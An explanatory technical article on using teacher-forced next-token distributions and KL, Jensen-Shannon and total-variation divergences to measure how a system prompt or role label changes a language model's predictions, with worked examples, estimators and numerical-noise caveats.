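# Measuring How Context Changes a Language Model's Behaviour with Teacher-Forced Next-Token Distributions

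## Next-token distributions, teacher forcing and KL divergence

A chatbot built on a large language model usually has a system prompt, a block of instructions that the operator places before the user's messages. Suppose the operator rewrites this prompt and wants to know how much the model's behaviour changes.

One way to measure the effect of changing a system prompt is to let the model write replies under the old and new prompts and have a judge compare them. Another, which doesn't require the model to write anything, is to place the same fixed text after each prompt and record the probability the model gives to every possible next token at each position. The size of the difference between the two sets of probabilities measures the effect of the change on that text, and is zero if they agree everywhere. Researchers usually report this difference as a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a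 quantity from information theory.

### Tokens and sampling

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, most tokens are whole words. In other languages, they tend to be smaller. For example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a 12-word German sentence. A model's vocabulary is the list of tokens it can read and produce. The models in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) have vocabularies of 33,000 to 152,000 tokens.

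A language model takes a sequence of tokens, called the context, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

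Software puts a system prompt before the user's message in a single string, and the model computes its next-token distribution from that whole string. A system prompt is therefore one kind of context prefix, meaning text that comes before the scored text and whose effect someone wants to measure. Other kinds include a label that marks a message as the user's or the assistant's, and the earlier turns of a conversation.

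To produce a response, a program draws one token at random from the next-token distribution, appends it to the context, and runs the model again on the longer context. It repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end of the response. Many programs first divide the scores by a number called the temperature. A temperature below 1 concentrates the distribution on its most likely tokens. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" in the example rises from 0.44 to 0.59.

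The loop makes it hard to isolate the effect of a prompt. If the reply opens with "Yes" under the old system prompt and "Sadly" under the new one, then from the second token on, the two contexts differ in both the system prompt and the reply so far. The second-token distributions alone are not enough to determine which of the two caused a difference between them.

### Teacher forcing

Teacher forcing means feeding a model a fixed text and reading its prediction at each position, regardless of what the model would have written itself. When comparing the model's predictions under two contexts, this keeps the reply so far the same in both.

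Teacher forcing comes from model training. At each position in a training text, the model receives the correct tokens up to that point and predicts the next one. The training program computes a loss equal to the negative log of the probability the model gave to the true next token, then adds that token to the context, even if the model favoured another. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) credits the idea to *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks* (Williams and Zipser, 1989), which dealt with an older architecture than the one used in today's models. According to *Professor Forcing* (2016), "teacher forcing" became another name for ordinary maximum-likelihood training in the literature on recurrent networks.

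Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that teacher forcing must be distinguished from free generation, in which the model's own outputs become its inputs. If a model has a 1% chance of generating a wrong token at each step, the chance of at least one wrong token within 200 steps is more than 86%. Under teacher forcing, the same model has a 99% chance of being right at every position, because each prediction starts from a correct history. A small difference at each position can therefore accompany a large difference between finished responses.

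A parlour game gives the intuition. In the Shannon game, after the information theorist Claude Shannon, one player guesses a hidden text piece by piece and learns the correct piece after each guess. Now let two people play on the same passage, and tell one of them beforehand that it comes from a legal contract. Both always have the same passage in front of them, so where their guesses differ, the hint is the reason. (With people, of course, the two players differ too. A language model can play both parts.)

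Measurement takes over the feeding from training and drops the rest. Nobody updates the model's weights, and no token counts as the right answer. The fixed text, or forced text, can be anything: a reply the model once gave, a paragraph from a book, an answer that a person wrote. Call its tokens y₁, y₂, … and the two prefixes c and c′. At position t the two distributions to compare are

P_t = p( · | c, y₁ … y_{t−1} ) and Q_t = p( · | c′, y₁ … y_{t−1} ).

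The dot stands for every token in the vocabulary. Running the model once over the prefix and text gives the distributions at all positions, so the whole comparison takes only two runs. But the output is large. For a text of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 152,000, each run produces 152 million probabilities.

Comparing whole next-token distributions takes more storage than comparing only the probability of the token that actually comes next, but it can detect changes that this single number misses. *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing* (Cífka and Liutkus, 2022) considers but rejects that probability as a basis for explaining predictions, because it depends on one token when the distribution may include many other plausible continuations. The model could assign the actual next token the same probability after two different prefixes but assign different probabilities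 to other tokens. When whole distributions are compared, the token at position t doesn't affect the comparison at t and serves only as context for later positions.

### Three distances between distributions

Each scored position now has two lists of probabilities, P and Q, over the same vocabulary. The KL divergence between them is

KL(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where the sum runs over every token x. Each term takes the log of the ratio between the two probabilities and weights it by P, so the whole is an average log ratio over tokens drawn from P. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Single terms can be negative, but the sum cannot, and it equals zero only if P and Q are identical. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, state the usual convention for a token with P(x) = 0: its term counts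 as zero.

Take a vocabulary of three tokens, with P = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) under the old system prompt and Q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) under the new one. Then

KL(P‖Q) = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.2355 − 0.0811 − 0.0693 ≈ 0.085 nats.

The 0.085 nats can be read as the average evidence that one token drawn from P gives for P over Q. About 27 independent draws would give an average total of 2.3 nats, which corresponds to odds of ten to one in favour of P.

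The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

Here M = (0.6, 0.25, 0.15) and the result is about 0.022 nats. The total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that P and Q give to any event, which comes to half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)| = ½ (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.2.

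The event is "the next token is the first one", which has probability 0.7 under one prompt and 0.5 under the other. Total variation also measures how well an ideal guesser can tell the prompts apart from one token. If a fair coin chooses the prompt and one token is drawn, the guesser will name the right prompt 60% of the time, which is one half plus half the total variation of 0.2.

KL divergence is not symmetric. In the example, putting Q first gives 0.092 nats instead of 0.085. The gap is small because P and Q are close. For small changes, both directions approach the same value, which grows with the square of the change, so doubling a small shift in the scores roughly quadruples the divergence. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this relationship to connect a shift in a model's internal state to the shift in its predictions.

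For larger changes, the direction can matter a lot. Suppose another new prompt leaves the first token's probability unchanged but moves nearly all of the third token's probability to the second.

| Q, compared with P = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | KL(P‖Q) | KL(Q‖P) | JS | TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.085 | 0.092 | 0.022 | 0.2 |
| (0.7, 0.299999, 0.000001) | 1.070 | 0.122 | 0.040 | 0.1 |

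The prompt that nearly eliminates a token makes half as large a change as the other prompt when measured by total variation, but more than twelve times as large a change when measured by KL(P‖Q). The token's probability falls from 0.1 under P to one in a million under Q. The log of the ratio between these probabilities is 11.5, and KL(P‖Q) gives it a weight of 0.1. In KL(Q‖P) the weight is only one in a million, so the token contributes almost nothing. KL(P‖Q) is therefore large when Q nearly rules out something that P produces fairly often, and KL(Q‖P) is large in the opposite case.

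KL divergence has no upper limit because the log ratio has none. KL(P‖Q) keeps rising as the third token becomes rarer, while total variation never exceeds 1 and Jensen-Shannon divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.693 nats. If Q(x) is exactly zero where P(x) is not, KL(P‖Q) is infinite. In theory, softmax never outputs an exact zero, but many programs truncate the distribution before sampling, keeping only the likeliest tokens and setting the rest to zero. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), which studies how reinforcement learning changes a model's predictions, uses Jensen-Shannon divergence partly for this reason. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* also prefers it because it is symmetric, bounded and numerically stable when two distributions barely overlap. However, it is somewhat less sensitive to the event in the second row of the table, a token that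 one prompt makes nearly impossible.

These divergences have no standard scale, so a reported value is hard to compare with others without knowing its direction and temperature. Cífka and Liutkus, who compared predictions from longer and shorter contexts, put the longest-context distribution first, so their divergence measures the information lost by shortening the context. Others put the altered distribution first. Temperature also changes the value. At a temperature of 0.5, the divergence between P and Q in the worked example is 0.17 nats, twice the earlier value, although the model's scores are the same.

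Computing the KL divergence at a single position is attractive because the sum has finitely many terms, so a computer can calculate it exactly. Over whole responses, the sum has infinitely many terms. The chain rule of probability links the two levels, but *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) points out that the link is not exact for teacher-forced text.

### Two contexts or two models

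These formulas apply wherever P and Q come from. Amini and colleagues list both main uses: finding out how a prompt affects a model, and keeping a model close to an earlier version of itself during training. The first compares contexts by changing the prefix while the model's weights stay fixed, and the second compares models by changing the weights while the prefix stays fixed.

Li and colleagues present the same message as the assistant's, the user's or the system's, and measure how much the model's predictions along the message change when only the role label differs. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) also compares contexts. In it, a base model writes solutions to 600 training problems, then rescores the same tokens under prompts that contain different amounts of help.

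*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) compares models by running a base model and several fine-tuned descendants over the same question-and-answer pairs and averaging KL(base‖trained) over the tokens. *Sparse but Critical* also compares a base model with versions of it after reinforcement learning. Measuring drift from fine-tuning, or the effect of unlearning (further training meant to remove knowledge from a model), also means comparing models, because the weights change. Research on jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) can compare prompts on a single model, since a jailbreak changes only the prompt, or compare models before and after safety training, which changes the weights.

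Training can change a model's predictions in the same way a prompt does. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes a method in which a "student" without a certain prompt learns to match the predictions of a "teacher" that has it, by minimising the KL divergence between them. If the training succeeded completely, comparing the student before and after training would give the same numbers as comparing the original model with and without the prompt.

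That is a special case that requires deliberate training. In general, results from comparing models do not automatically hold for comparing contexts, or vice versa. As the forced text grows longer, the prefix gets further from the tokens being predicted and both sides share more context, and the prefix's influence may fade or persist. Changed weights are used directly in computing every prediction, however long the text and whatever the prompt, including prompts that nobody tested.

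The two kinds of study also need different controls. Any rewording of a prefix moves the predictions a little, so a study of contexts needs to measure the effect of an irrelevant rewording. Li and colleagues did this by changing one ordinary word in a framing sentence. A study of two models needs to estimate how far two training runs would drift apart for reasons unrelated to the training under study. The two models must also share a vocabulary, or the sum over tokens has no meaning. One model in two contexts always meets this condition. So if fine-tuning shifts a model's predictions at only a few positions in a text, that is no reason to expect a new system prompt to do the same.

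## Measuring the effect of a prefix on a fixed text

Measuring a prefix's effect takes two prefixes, one forced text and a model whose probabilities the researcher can read. The procedure is:

1. Choose prefixes c and c′ and a forced text. Pass each prefix and the text through the model's chat template, the code that joins a conversation into one string and marks who is speaking.
2. Run the model once on each string and record the next-token distribution at every position.
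3. Pair the distributions that predict the same token of the forced text. These are P_t and Q_t.
4. Remove control tokens, such as the marker that ends a turn, from both distributions and rescale the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one.
5. Compute the per-token divergence KL(P_t‖Q_t) at each scored position.
6. Take the mean or median over positions, then combine the results for different texts.

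The pairing in step 3 is easy to get wrong by one position. A model's output at position t predicts token t + 1, so the prediction for the text's first token is at the last token of the prefix. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) gives the scored positions as m to n − 1 for a prompt of m tokens and a response that ends at token n. The paper compares an original model with a copy that stores its weights at lower precision, but the same indexing works for comparing two prefixes, with m set to the length of each prefix.

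Prefixes of different lengths also shift the text to different positions, which models use in computing their predictions, but this seems to matter little. Vegeto (2026), in *Right Reset*, deleted everything before a given point in a document and kept the original position numbers for the tokens after it. In a check on Qwen2.5, renumbering those tokens gave equivalent results. When Li and colleagues matched positions across role labels in Qwen3.8-27B, the internal difference between the roles remained at every layer.

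Removing control tokens in step 4 can change the measured divergence. Suppose one prefix gives two ordinary words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 and the end-of-turn marker 0.1, while the other gives them 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.23 nats. If the marker is removed and the remaining probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, both distributions become two thirds and one third, and the divergence is zero. Removing control tokens makes sense when the prefixes differ in a role label, because some templates close an assistant's turn differently from a user's. But a study of whether a system prompt shortens replies should keep them, since the effect would appear in the probability of the end-of-turn marker.

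The choice in step 6 of how to summarise the positions can matter even more. If 49 positions have a divergence of 0.01 nats and one has 5 nats, the mean is 0.11 and the median is 0.01. Li and colleagues use the median, which describes a typical position and is not affected by rare large changes. *Displacement Is Not Direction* pools the response tokens of all samples before averaging, so long responses count for more. Some studies also leave out the start of the text, where predictions are most erratic. *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026), which compares the probabilities of a poem's tokens under different prompts, starts its curve fit at position 10, and Vegeto skips one position.

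### Using only the token that occurs

A cheaper method records only the probability of the token that actually comes next in the text, and takes the log of the ratio between its values on the two sides:

ln( P_t(y_t) / Q_t(y_t) ).

The log ratio depends on which token comes next, while the full KL divergence depends only on the two distributions. In the earlier example, with P = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and Q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the log ratio is 0.34 if the first token comes next, −0.41 if the second does and −0.69 if the third does. Over many tokens sampled from P, it averages 0.085 nats, which is KL(P‖Q). Over tokens sampled from Q, it averages −0.092, which is −KL(Q‖P). A person's writing follows neither distribution, so its average could lie anywhere between −0.69 and 0.34.

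Vegeto points out that the tokens of ordinary documents are not samples from the model, so the log ratio is a biased estimate of the KL divergence. He was looking for good places to cut a long document into chunks. At each candidate cut, he removed everything before it, reran the model on the next 24 tokens and compared the predictions with and without the earlier text. This compares two prefixes, one of which is empty.

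Although the log ratio is biased, it ranked the cuts usefully. Across six models, the cuts selected using the log ratio had a lower full KL than the rejected candidates, by an average of 0.27 to 1.48 depending on the model. The best methods that score a text in only one context achieved margins of 0.08 to 0.48. The log ratio can therefore help find where a prefix matters, even though its value is not a reliable measure of how much the prefix matters there.

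The gap between the log ratio and the KL divergence also contains information about who wrote the text. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, score each token once after its full prefix and once after only the token before it. They subtract the KL divergence between the two distributions from the log ratio, add up the differences and divide by a standard deviation. If the scoring model had written the text, the expected difference at each position would be zero. For another writer whose next-token distribution is r, it is

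Σₓ ( r(x) − P(x) ) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) ),

which is positive when the writer favours tokens that benefit from the earlier context more than the model does. On three benchmarks of unedited human and AI text, the score ranked a random AI text above a random human one about 95% of the time. That is useful for detecting AI text, but it is a nuisance when measuring a prefix: two forced texts can have different average log ratios because of their authors, even if the prefix changes the model's distributions by the same amount.

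*Production and Perception in LLMs* avoids cancellation by averaging the absolute difference between the two probabilities, but this measure gives little weight to rare tokens. A fall from 0.01 to 0.000001 counts as about 0.01, the same as a fall from 0.50 to 0.49.

### Scoring one position after a question

Another measurement goes to the opposite extreme and uses the whole vocabulary at only one position. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measured how far a statement placed before a question changes a model's answer, such as "The capital of Slovenia is Oz" before a question about Slovenia's capital. Their persuasion score is the KL divergence between the answer distribution after this statement and a baseline distribution. Calculating it over every possible answer takes too much computation, so in practice they use the next-token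 distribution right after the question. In the terms used here, the question is the forced text and its last token is the only scored position.

The baseline is the model's answer distribution averaged over the contexts that might precede the question, not its answer to the bare question. Because of this averaging, the mean persuasion score measures how much information the context gives about the answer, and each statement's score depends on which other statements are in the set. If the baseline is an equal mixture of 600 contexts, the averaging also prevents any statement from scoring more than ln 600, about 6.4 nats.

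Du and colleagues tested the score on 122 topics, with 600 contexts for each. In Pythia-6.9B, they compared contexts that led the model to give the answer they stated with contexts that left its original answer unchanged. The successful contexts had significantly higher scores in 59% of topics for open questions, but only 34% for yes-or-no questions. The researchers suggest that a general tendency to answer "Yes" or "No" may explain the weaker result. These results modestly support treating the score as a measure of persuasion.

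Du and colleagues also acknowledge a problem with using only the first token. If the model's original answer is "San Diego" and the context says "San Francisco", both answers begin with "San", so the score can miss the change. *DYNAMICQA* (2024) proposes a score that averages the distributions over all tokens of an answer before comparing answers with and without the context. This covers the whole answer, but it includes text that can differ between the two conditions.

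Another general limitation of KL divergence is that it measures the size of a change but not its direction. In *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) propose a score that measures movement towards a chosen target answer. In its simplest form, the score is the change in the target's probability and runs from −1 to 1. A more general form uses the Wasserstein distance. The researcher sets a cost for moving probability between each pair of answers, and the distance is the lowest total cost of turning one distribution into the other. With film ratings, for instance, a move from 2 to 4 counts as progress towards 5. The method needs a finite list of answers, so it suits ratings and multiple-choice questions better than the continuation of a long text.

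Any of these scores can detect changes that leave the model's top answer the same. In one test, Nguyen and colleagues placed one negative film review at different points among nine positive ones. Their distance-based score showed that the negative review had more influence at the start or end than in the middle, in all four sizes of Qwen2.5 they tested. The model's most likely rating did not show this pattern.

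*ProvenAI* (2026) proves that if removing part of a context changes the most likely answer, the KL divergence is positive at the first token where the answers differ. If the model gave its top token a probability of at least 90% with the full context, the divergence there is at least 0.32 nats. The divergence can also be positive when the answer stays the same, and the proof includes an example where it is 0.092 nats and the top token does not change.

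### Keeping only the likeliest tokens

A researcher who has a model's weights can record the probability of every token. Many commercial services return probabilities for only the k most likely tokens. Leaving out the rest can lower the measured divergence, raise it or make it infinite, as can the truncation that many programs apply before sampling.

If we keep only the top two tokens of P = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and Q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) from the earlier example, both distributions keep the same two tokens. After rescaling, KL(P‖Q) falls from 0.085 to 0.054 nats. If we swap Q's last two probabilities, so that Q = (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), the full divergence is 0.126 nats, but P and Q no longer keep the same tokens. The second token has a probability of 0.22 in the truncated P and zero in the truncated Q, so KL(P‖Q) becomes infinite. Truncation also raises the total variation from 0.2 to 0.375.

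Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, show how large the effect of truncation can be. They ran the same Qwen3-0.6B weights on the same prompt in vLLM and SGLang, two programs for serving models to users. This is a comparison of two implementations of a model, not of two contexts. For whole responses of 500 tokens, they estimated these total variation distances:

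| Tokens kept at each position | Total variation distance | Part due to mismatched lists |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.06 |

The last column comes from responses containing at least one token that one program could produce and the other had cut. Each such response makes the measured KL infinite. The distance was still falling at 100 tokens, so Price and colleagues do not estimate what it would be without truncation. They recommend reporting k with the result.

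A safer way to shorten the list is to take the k most likely tokens under P, read their probabilities under both distributions and combine all other tokens into a single "other" entry. This merging may lower the KL divergence but cannot raise it. The method needs probabilities for the same tokens under both distributions, which a service that returns only the top k tokens of each distribution may not provide. Another option is to give every missing token a small made-up probability. Price and colleagues object that this has no general guarantee of accuracy and that someone has to choose the value.

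### One message in three roles

Li and colleagues use the full procedure to compare role labels across 25 open-weight models. The labelled message opens the conversation, and in the Assistant version the label attributes the message to the model, although the model did not write it.

The results come from 75 texts, separate from the 75 that Li and colleagues used to fit their internal measurements. Each is a neutral description of 49 to 65 tokens, for example of a ledger page with three entries, and contains no "I" or "you", role names or instructions. The set is less varied than its size suggests, because it has 15 wordings, each in five versions that differ only in their numbers.

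For each text, the paper computes the divergence between the Assistant and User versions, the Assistant and System versions, and the User and System versions. It takes the median over every position in the message except the last, and adds up the medians for the 75 texts. It divides the two sums that involve the Assistant role by the User–System sum, and uses the smaller ratio to describe the model. If this ratio is above 1, the model's own role, Assistant, is further from both the User and System roles than those two are from each other.

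The models are grouped by two other tests. The first checks for an internal mark, which a model has if, in some layer past the first third of the network, the Assistant version stands apart from the other two in at least 80% of the texts. In the second, the model is asked who wrote the message, and it counts as recognising its own messages if it answers "you" sufficiently more often for Assistant messages than for the others. Every model that passed the second test also had the mark.

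| Group | Models | Own role relative to external roles | External roles relative to an ordinary word |
|---|---|---|---|
| No internal mark | 12 | 0.46 | 2.9 |
| Mark, no recognition | 6 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Mark and recognition | 7 | 5.1 | 2.4 |

The values are medians across the models in each group. The last column comes from the ordinary-word control, in which the text is a User message both times but the sentence before it changes, for example from "The following is the hospital's record:" to "The following is the school's record:". The control uses 32 such pairs, covering places, times, names, feelings, occupations, organisations, weather and objects, and each model's result is the median over them.

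In the models that recognise their own messages, changing an ordinary word causes a median of 8% as much divergence as switching the role label between Assistant and User. In the models with no mark, the median is 81%, so for a typical model in that group, labelling a message as its own changes its predictions only a little more than replacing "hospital" with "school". A study that reported only that the divergence between roles was positive would have found an effect of the role label in both groups and missed this difference.

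The versions sometimes differ in more than the role name. Some chat templates insert an empty reasoning block before an Assistant message. When Li and colleagues removed this block in Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning, the mark on the message text shrank from all 64 layers to 9, and the probability of the answer "you" for the model's own messages fell from 0.79 to 0.10. These figures describe internal states and answers, but the divergence compares the same strings, so it probably reflects the formatting too. However, phi-4 and Granite-4.1-30B have the mark even though their templates add no such formatting.

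In four of the models, the template supplies a default system message, which the text replaces in the System version. The divergence between the User and System versions then includes the effect of losing that default message, which can make the model's own role look less distinctive. All four models are in the group with no mark, but this effect cannot fully explain the group's low ratio, because the other eight models in the group have no default message.

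Li and colleagues also tested 17 models with the message placed after a user's request, where an assistant's reply would normally come. Group and divergence ratio were about as strongly related there as in the main test (rank correlations of 0.67 and 0.68, respectively). They separately measured how far into the message the difference lasts.

### From internal states to divergence

The divergence depends on the difference between the model's internal states in the two runs. At each position, the last layer produces a long list of numbers, the state, from which the model computes its score for every token. If the two prefixes lead to states that differ by a small amount δ, the divergence is approximately

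KL(P‖Q) ≈ ½ δᵀFδ.

Here F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the output distribution is to a small movement of the state in each direction. Doubling a small δ roughly quadruples the divergence because the divergence is approximately quadratic in δ. If δ points in a direction that does not affect the output, the divergence is zero however large δ is.

The same approximation is easier to calculate from the scores. Let d(x) be the change in token x's score from one prefix to the other. Then the divergence is about half the variance of d, with each token weighted by its probability under P. If every score changes by the same amount, the variance is zero, which is correct because the softmax probabilities don't change.

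For P = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and Q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the approximation gives 0.076 nats, close to the exact 0.085. For the earlier example in which Q nearly eliminates the third token, it gives 6.1 nats, but the exact value is 1.07. The approximation therefore works well for small changes but poorly when a prefix almost rules out a likely token.

Li and colleagues use it to make a testable prediction. Suppose that, in the last layer, the Assistant version of a message is twice as far from the User and System versions as those two are from each other. If the output is equally sensitive to both differences, the ratio of divergences should be about four. More generally, the ratio of divergences should grow with the square of the ratio of distances.

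Across the 25 models, the ranking by distance agreed closely with the ranking by divergence, with a correlation of 0.94. The fitted exponent was 1.57, with a 95% interval from 1.25 to 2.13, which includes the predicted value of 2 near its upper end. At 1.57, doubling the distance ratio about triples the divergence ratio instead of quadrupling it. The fitted exponent may be below 2 because some of the differences are too large for the approximation, or because the output is less sensitive to the mark than to other directions, but the test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

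Such a correlation is partly built in, since the model computes its predictions from the last-layer state. An intervention gives stronger evidence that the mark itself causes the divergence. In six models, one of them tested both with and without reasoning, Li and colleagues replaced the Assistant version's values along eight internal directions per layer with those from the User version. This left 6–26% of the divergence between the two versions, while replacing the values along eight random directions left 92–97%.

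### The noise floor

The measured divergence may not be zero even when both prefixes are the same, because a served model can return slightly different probabilities for the same query. Computers round the results of arithmetic, and the rounding can depend on the order of operations, which changes with the hardware, the software and the other requests the server is processing.

Price and colleagues measured this variation in five Qwen models as σ, the typical relative error in a returned probability. The noise depended on the routine used to compute attention, the operation that lets a model draw on earlier tokens. The cuDNN routine was noisy even when a query ran alone. FlashAttention-2 and a plain mathematical routine gave identical results across repeated runs of a query on its own, and became noisy only when the server grouped the query with varying requests from other users.

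In their vLLM tests, σ was about 0.0003 when they scored responses in the same batches that had produced them, and 0.019 when they used smaller batches with changing contents. Under the quadratic approximation, the KL divergence between two independent noisy readings of the same distribution is about σ² nats, which gives a noise floor of about 0.0004 nats per position at σ = 0.019. This is much smaller than a divergence of 0.085 nats, but KL divergence is never negative, so the noise at different positions cannot cancel out and would add about 0.36 nats to the total over 1,000 tokens.

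An average noise level can also be misleading, because a few positions are much noisier than the rest. In the calibration on Qwen3-0.6B, the noisiest position had about 100 times the mean variance. A single large value in a noisy measurement is therefore weak evidence that the prefix matters at that token. Repeated queries also sometimes returned different sets of top tokens, so when the distributions are truncated, even comparing a model with itself can give an infinite KL divergence.

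Repeating each query helps separate noise from a real difference. The researcher averages the returned probabilities on each side before computing the distance, because averaging the distances themselves would keep the noise in. Price and colleagues demonstrate this by comparing implementations of attention on the same weights. From individual readings, they could not tell a pair of identical routines from a pair of different ones. With more repeats, the distance between cuDNN and the software's "automatic" setting, which was in fact using cuDNN, kept falling, as did the distance between cuDNN and an independent copy of itself. The distance between the plain mathematical routine and FlashAttention-2 levelled off above zero, which showed a real difference.

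Both vLLM and SGLang have a function that scores a finished text in one call, but it uses a different computation from the one that generates text. When Price and colleagues used SGLang's function to score SGLang's own responses, it assigned zero probability to at least one token in 37% of them. The results were almost identical on every repeat, so repeating the query would not have exposed or removed the error. The researchers avoided it by replaying each response through the normal generation process and forcing the program to choose the recorded token at every step. Comparing two prefixes is therefore risky if the probabilities for one come from the original generation and those for the other come from a later scoring call, because the measured difference would include the effect of the software as well as that of the prefix.

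Someone who runs a model locally may be able to eliminate numerical noise by using a suitable attention routine and a fixed batch. Irrelevant wording will still affect the results, and repeating the queries does not reduce that effect. Measuring that effect requires a control, such as changing one ordinary word, as Li and colleagues did.

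## Who wrote the fixed text, and what the measurement then estimates

When a researcher compares two system prompts, the forced text could be a reply the model wrote under the old prompt, a reply it wrote under the new one, or a page from a novel. The measured divergence for the same two prompts can differ several-fold between these texts, and only some of the texts show how much the model's own replies would change.

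### From single tokens to whole responses

Call the two contexts A and B, and let A(y) and B(y) be the probabilities that the model writes the whole response y in each. As before, P_t and Q_t are the next-token distributions at position t, with P_t from context A. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, including the marker that ends it, so the log ratio for the response is a sum:

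ln( A(y) / B(y) ) = Σ_t ln( P_t(y_t) / Q_t(y_t) ).

The sequence-level divergence KL(A‖B) is the average of this log ratio over responses sampled in context A. To work out the average for one position t, group the responses by their first t − 1 tokens. All responses in a group share the same P_t and Q_t, and their next token is a draw from P_t, so their average log ratio at that position is KL(P_t‖Q_t). Averaging over the groups and adding up the positions gives the chain rule:

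KL(A‖B) = Σ_t E_{y∼A} [ KL(P_t‖Q_t) ].

Here E_{y∼A} means the average over responses sampled in context A, and positions after the end of a response count as zero.

The chain rule lets a researcher use teacher forcing to measure how much whole responses differ between contexts A and B. The researcher samples responses in context A, feeds each one to the model in both contexts, adds up the per-token divergences for each response and averages the sums. This gives an unbiased estimate of KL(A‖B), meaning that over many repetitions of the experiment the estimates average to the true value, even if each repetition uses only a few responses. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) uses the same decomposition to compare a model in training with a fixed reference model.

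To estimate KL(B‖A), the responses must come from context B, and Q_t must be the first distribution in the divergence at each token. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) derives both directions of the divergence for a student model and its teacher. If the researcher cuts every response off after 200 tokens, the sum estimates the divergence between the two distributions over those first 200 tokens, which is never larger than the divergence over full responses.

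### A refusal at the first token

Suppose a user makes a borderline request, which the model refuses with probability 0.99 in context A and 0.5 in context B. The first token, "Sorry" or "Sure", settles the matter, and the two contexts give identical predictions at the other 99 positions of a 100-token response. Only one term of the chain rule is above zero:

KL(A‖B) = 0.99 ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.676 − 0.039 ≈ 0.64 nats.

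The mean per token is 0.006 nats, and the median is zero. The same change in behaviour would give a mean of 0.0006 nats in a 1,000-token response. If scoring starts at the second token, as in studies that skip the erratic start of a text, the divergence is zero at every scored position, even though the model refuses almost every time in one context and only half the time in the other.

The sum is therefore the better summary of how much whole responses differ. Multiplying a mean pooled over the tokens of all responses by the average response length recovers the average sum. This does not work if the mean is taken within each response first and then averaged across responses. Suppose half the responses have 10 tokens and half have 1,000, and the per-token divergences add up to 1 nat in every response. The pooled mean is 0.002 nats and the mean of the response means is 0.05. Multiplying by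 the average length of 505 tokens gives the correct average sum of 1 nat for the pooled mean, but about 25 nats for the mean of the response means.

### Estimating the divergence from a sample

A simpler estimate of KL(A‖B) averages the log ratio ln(A(y)/B(y)) over responses sampled in context A. It is also unbiased, but it can be negative, which KL divergence never is. In the refusal example, a refusal has a log ratio of 0.68, while a compliant reply has a log ratio of −3.91 because it is far more likely in context B. With five sampled responses, the average is negative whenever at least one complies, which happens about 5% of the time.

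Replacing negative estimates with zero introduces bias, as *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) points out. In the refusal example, the estimate from a single response would average 0.68 nats instead of 0.64.

John Schulman proposed another remedy, which many training libraries use. It adds B(y)/A(y) − 1 to each log ratio. The added term averages zero over responses from A, and the total for each response is never negative. In the refusal example, the total is 0.19 for a refusal and 45 for a compliant reply. The long-run average is still 0.64, but 99 responses in 100 are refusals, which give less than a third of that.

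Amini and colleagues instead propose summing the full per-token divergences, none of which can be negative. In the refusal example, every response gives exactly 0.64 nats, because the divergence at the first position doesn't depend on which token the model then draws.

Amini and colleagues tested the estimators by comparing a GPT-2 model trained on film reviews with a copy fine-tuned to write positive ones. They took 512 prompts of two to eight tokens from real reviews and sampled 4,000 responses to each from the fine-tuned copy. With one response per prompt, the simple estimate and the sum of full divergences both averaged 6.76 nats, with standard deviations of 0.16 and 0.11. The simple estimate would need about twice as many responses to be as precise as the sum. Schulman's version averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. Amini and colleagues attribute the low average to numerical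 instability. The large spread came from occasional negative reviews that the original model was far more likely to write than the fine-tuned copy was.

The sum of full divergences can have a higher variance than the simple estimate. Amini and colleagues also offered a proof that this never happens, but *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the original paper, gives a counterexample. At a single position, replacing the log ratio with its average over possible next tokens cannot raise the variance. However, the log ratios at different positions can offset one another, and the replacement can undo this.

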